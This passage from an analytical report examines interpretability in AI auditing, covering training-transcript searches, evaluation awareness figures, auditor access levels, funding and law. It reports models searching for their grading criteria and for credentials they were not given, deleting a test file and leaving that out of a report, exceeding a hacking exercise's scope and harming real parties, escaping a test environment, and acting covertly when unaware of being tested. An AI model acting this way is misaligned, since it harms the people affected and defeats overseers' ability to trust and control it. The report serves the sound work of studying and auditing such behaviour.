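Anthropic also used interpretability to search for problems during training. It selected sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged the training transcripts in which they were most active. An AI system sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, and people read the most worrying. In one transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation"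 was active. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way. Most of the mock audits provide no such evidence that interpretability changed what a developer did.

Explaining why the model misbehaved was harder. In one coding session, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic strongly amplified the feature, the model more often stopped and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the credential search, because the model approached the task by ordinary means instead. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a feature's correct label whether it makes the model more or less likely to misbehave.

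The tools also gave conflicting results. In another session, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify such files, and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading for about a tenth of the words, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer, partly because the signal appeared so often, and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. This explanation is plausible, but the conflict weakens the hope that several internal methods will confirm one another's results. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about grading affected the model's behavior.

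Anthropic tried to explain how later training had changed the model's misbehaviour, but found little it could attribute to particular internal mechanisms. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour worked better. Similarly, a text search could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in the hidden-objective game.

### Effects on risk judgements

Interpretability has had less visible influence on the overall risk ratings that developers publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reported evidence from Mythos 5's internals that the model recognised some of its own reckless actions as transgressive. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty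 after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, rather than to this evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute had made one such disclosure on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The rating changed because of observed behaviour, after months of readings of model internals had not changed it.

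Interpretability can still affect how much weight a risk assessment puts on behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment across all contexts is unlikely, based partly on the company's alignment assessments. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Better measurements of evaluation awareness would help show how serious that limitation is.

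The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a new measurement of evaluation awareness. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) examines it in detail in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns and did not require any effect on behaviour.

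The main objection from cheema is that the card gives little or no estimate of whether evaluation awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, since a model that behaves better because it recognises a test could receive the same score as one that behaves worse, but only the first would make an audit too reassuring. The suppression experiment on Mythos Preview had at least addressed this question.

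The published risk rating did not change with the new measurement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk remained "low", but complained that such judgements come down to "vibes". Without a stated rule for how a 43% score should affect the rating, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic gave the finding too little weight.

The UK AI Security Institute's own tests also point to widespread evaluation awareness. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 43%, because considering the possibility is a much lower bar than acting on it. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and concluded that other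 methods of oversight can't yet fully replace reading models' reasoning.

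## Who funds this research and which outsiders can use it

In Recommendation 6, Brundage et al. asked developers and research funders to direct interpretability research towards risk assessment and auditing. Several funders have since supported interpretability research, usually within wider AI safety programmes. Outside evaluators have gained more access to advanced models, but they still mostly test the models' outputs rather than their internals.

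### Funding

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, but it gave no budget. Its rationale was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. This is closer to risk assessment than to auditing, since it concerns whether the government can rely on a system, not whether outsiders can check a developer's claims.

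The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project the same month with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The project supports several fields, including interpretability. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving, said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research. Several of the 21 research areas it listed concerned model internals, including practical uses of white-box methods.

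These figures don't give a total for interpretability, because both sums cover AI safety research in general and exclude what developers spend on their own teams. They also don't show that the 2020 report influenced any funder.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues again called for funding in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They asked philanthropists, governments and leading developers to fund research and pilots that would make the most demanding kinds of audit feasible and affordable. This request is narrower than recommendation 6 and easier to check, since anyone can ask whether such an audit has taken place.

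### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for giving auditors white-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They wrote that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had until then involved only black-box access and limited documentation.

A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter around it. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

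Auditors with white-box access can get round these problems in several ways. They can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures directly. They can train a copy of the model a little further to see whether dangerous abilities that safety training suppressed come back. They can also study the model's internal representations.

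For this last use, Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless conversations. The logic is sound, because a model can't adapt to information it doesn't represent. But a capable language model will almost certainly represent a user's stated politics whether or not it panders, so a model that doesn't pander would rarely pass the test. Even if one classifier failed to detect this information, a more complex one might succeed.

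Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and internal test results. The hidden-objective game supports this, since the winning teams had the training data as well as the model.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on the advantages of black-box access and regard it as the minimum every auditor should have. An auditor can attribute a bad output to the system with certainty, while they consider other kinds of evidence less conclusive. The same test works on systems built in different ways, and the auditor can reuse it after the developer changes the training method. Black-box audits also cost less and don't require a company to reveal proprietary algorithms or data.

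To decide when an auditor needs more than this, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that a hiring tool does not discriminate, and rejects it only if the evidence against it passes a threshold. The choice of presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. Two probabilities then describe how good the test is:

false-alarm rate = P(reject the presumption | it is true)

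power = P(reject the presumption | it is false)

An auditor can increase the statistical power of a test for discrimination in a hiring tool by submitting more applications and comparing the results for different groups. Such an audit may need only black-box access. Extra tests add no power against a model that perfectly conceals a hidden objective, as Seth and Sankarapu's argument implies. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would not help, because the developer would have only the same tests to offer. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence, which requires more access.

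The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient and can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows best practice. But they think full access to the process of building a model is often unnecessary, partly because an audit tailored to one system is hard to repeat on others. That objection applies to interpretability, since a probe trained on one model's activations will not normally work on another's.

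### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to a sequel to the 2020 report, and it is much more specific about access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Each level adds to the access available at the one below. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are what Brundage and colleagues expected in January 2026.

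| Level | Access to models | Use of model internals | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Black-box access to several versions, with their written reasoning and output scores | None listed | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| 2: moderate | Grey-box access to key systems | Investigating sandbagging and other behaviour that is hard to detect | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
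| 3: high | White-box access to all models | Comprehensive interpretability research | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | As level 3, plus inspection of what is actually deployed | No further interpretability methods listed | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on significant investment beginning soon. At these prices, the £15 million that launched the Alignment Project would pay for level 3 oversight of a single company for only a few years. The recommended starting point for all frontier developers was level 1, and the near-term goal for the most advanced was level 2.

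A level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At level 2, the auditor spends at least several months gathering direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A level 3 audit runs for years, and the auditor may examine any system or decision. A level 4 audit is meant to catch even a determined and well-resourced cheat, through methods such as unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records of computing use.

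These levels mainly address deception by the company, but a model can also mislead its own developer. Even if an honest company opened everything to a level 3 auditor, the auditor could miss a hidden objective that the available tools can't find. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques would remain at this level. For level 3, they call for "comprehensive interpretability research" but don't name the methods or the error rates those methods would have to achieve. White-box tools helped little in some mock audits, so an auditor could do a great deal of this research without learning much.

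### What outside evaluators have received

As of September 2026, most outside evaluators still tested models through an external interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes two exceptions, in which evaluators worked with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents.

The first took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. They could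 not query the model involved, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Using the agents cost roughly $400,000, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire level 1 audit.

The evaluators studied the monitoring systems in one visit and the agents' recorded behaviour in the other, so neither visit was an example of outsiders using interpretability on an unreleased model. Both visits were also shorter than the months that level 2 requires. Seth and Sankarapu had written in May that methods such as deception probes existed, but that independent evaluators working under current laws lacked the weights, activations and test data needed to run them.

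Evaluators may soon get more access. Amodei has said Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators assess a model's alignment throughout its life, with the same access as the company's senior alignment researchers. At Anthropic, that should in principle include the interpretability tools used for its system cards. Charnock and colleagues also want continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter, and say few organisations are qualified to do the work.

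In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* made a more specific request. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, the institute where Brundage now works. They argue that evaluators with only black-box access must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness affects the results. They ask for a model's activations, its unedited written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. If a company uses steering to make a model less aware of being tested, they want outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

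Apollo supports this with an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. However, the researchers edited the model's written reasoning, so the experiment supports giving evaluators more than black-box access but doesn't show that they need access to activations. The argument for activations rests more on Anthropic's own experiments and on the concern that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it evaluates models for the leading developers.

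Under the proposal's general rule of parity, outside evaluators should get the equivalent of any access that a company's internal evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it. This avoids a list of methods that would soon be out of date. But parity gives outsiders no extra access at a company that does no interpretability work of its own, and a company that wanted to keep outsiders away from its models' internals could do less of that work.

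### Why developers refuse, and how they could share safely

A model's weights are among its developer's most valuable assets, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report for the think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven kinds of security risk in outside evaluation. These risks include theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after an evaluation should have ended. They find that, as a result, developers restrict access and evaluators lack the information they need.

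Keeping the weights secret does not remove the danger. Casper and colleagues point out that an evaluator might be able to reconstruct them from the products of weights and activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies could also pass on what they have learned, even without meaning to.

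One answer is for evaluators to study the model in secure rooms at the developer's premises, as Casper and colleagues suggest. They compare this arrangement to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. The evaluators would sign non-disclosure agreements, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be more likely than evaluators to leak know-how, since developers regularly recruit researchers from one another. Charnock and colleagues also prefer evaluators to work on site, and the METR visits show that developers can host them, at least for short periods.

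The other answer is remote access that releases measurements but not weights, which Casper and colleagues call *de facto* white-box access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a design that combines hardware that protects the model while it runs, a standard interface through which evaluators take internal measurements, and controls on what leaves the system. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested related technology, so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

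Such a system would suit some interpretability methods better than others. Suppose a model computes 10,000 activations for each word at one layer, and an evaluator wants to check a 1,000-word response. There would be 10 million activations, but the protected system could run a linear probe on them and release a single score. A strict limit on outgoing data would therefore hardly affect an auditor with a probe for a specific claim. It would hinder a risk assessor much more if they wanted to explore the activations for an unknown problem, unless they could also do that inside the system.

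### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to addressing access to model internals. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The evaluators must receive "appropriate" access, but the code specifies only that this may follow best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes reading these as black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, but this interpretation is not a legal rule. According to Apollo Research, the code is more explicit about a developer's own evaluators, whose access should include activations where appropriate.

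California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Among other duties, developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party to judge whether a model was safe, but Seth and Sankarapu note that SB 53 dropped this requirement. They compare the access that each law's evidence implicitly assumes with the access outside evaluators normally get. They judge that better access arrangements could close the gap for the European rules, but that the tools now in wide use could not close it for SB 53.

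In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably, as a first step. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. Singer and colleagues still conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They say the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York, which passed the RAISE Act, and in Illinois. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Charnock and colleagues, that audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, which is different from checking what a model does internally.

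In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

For now, federal policy relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will hire their own auditors, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues say has caused recurring problems in other industries. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to provide the money.
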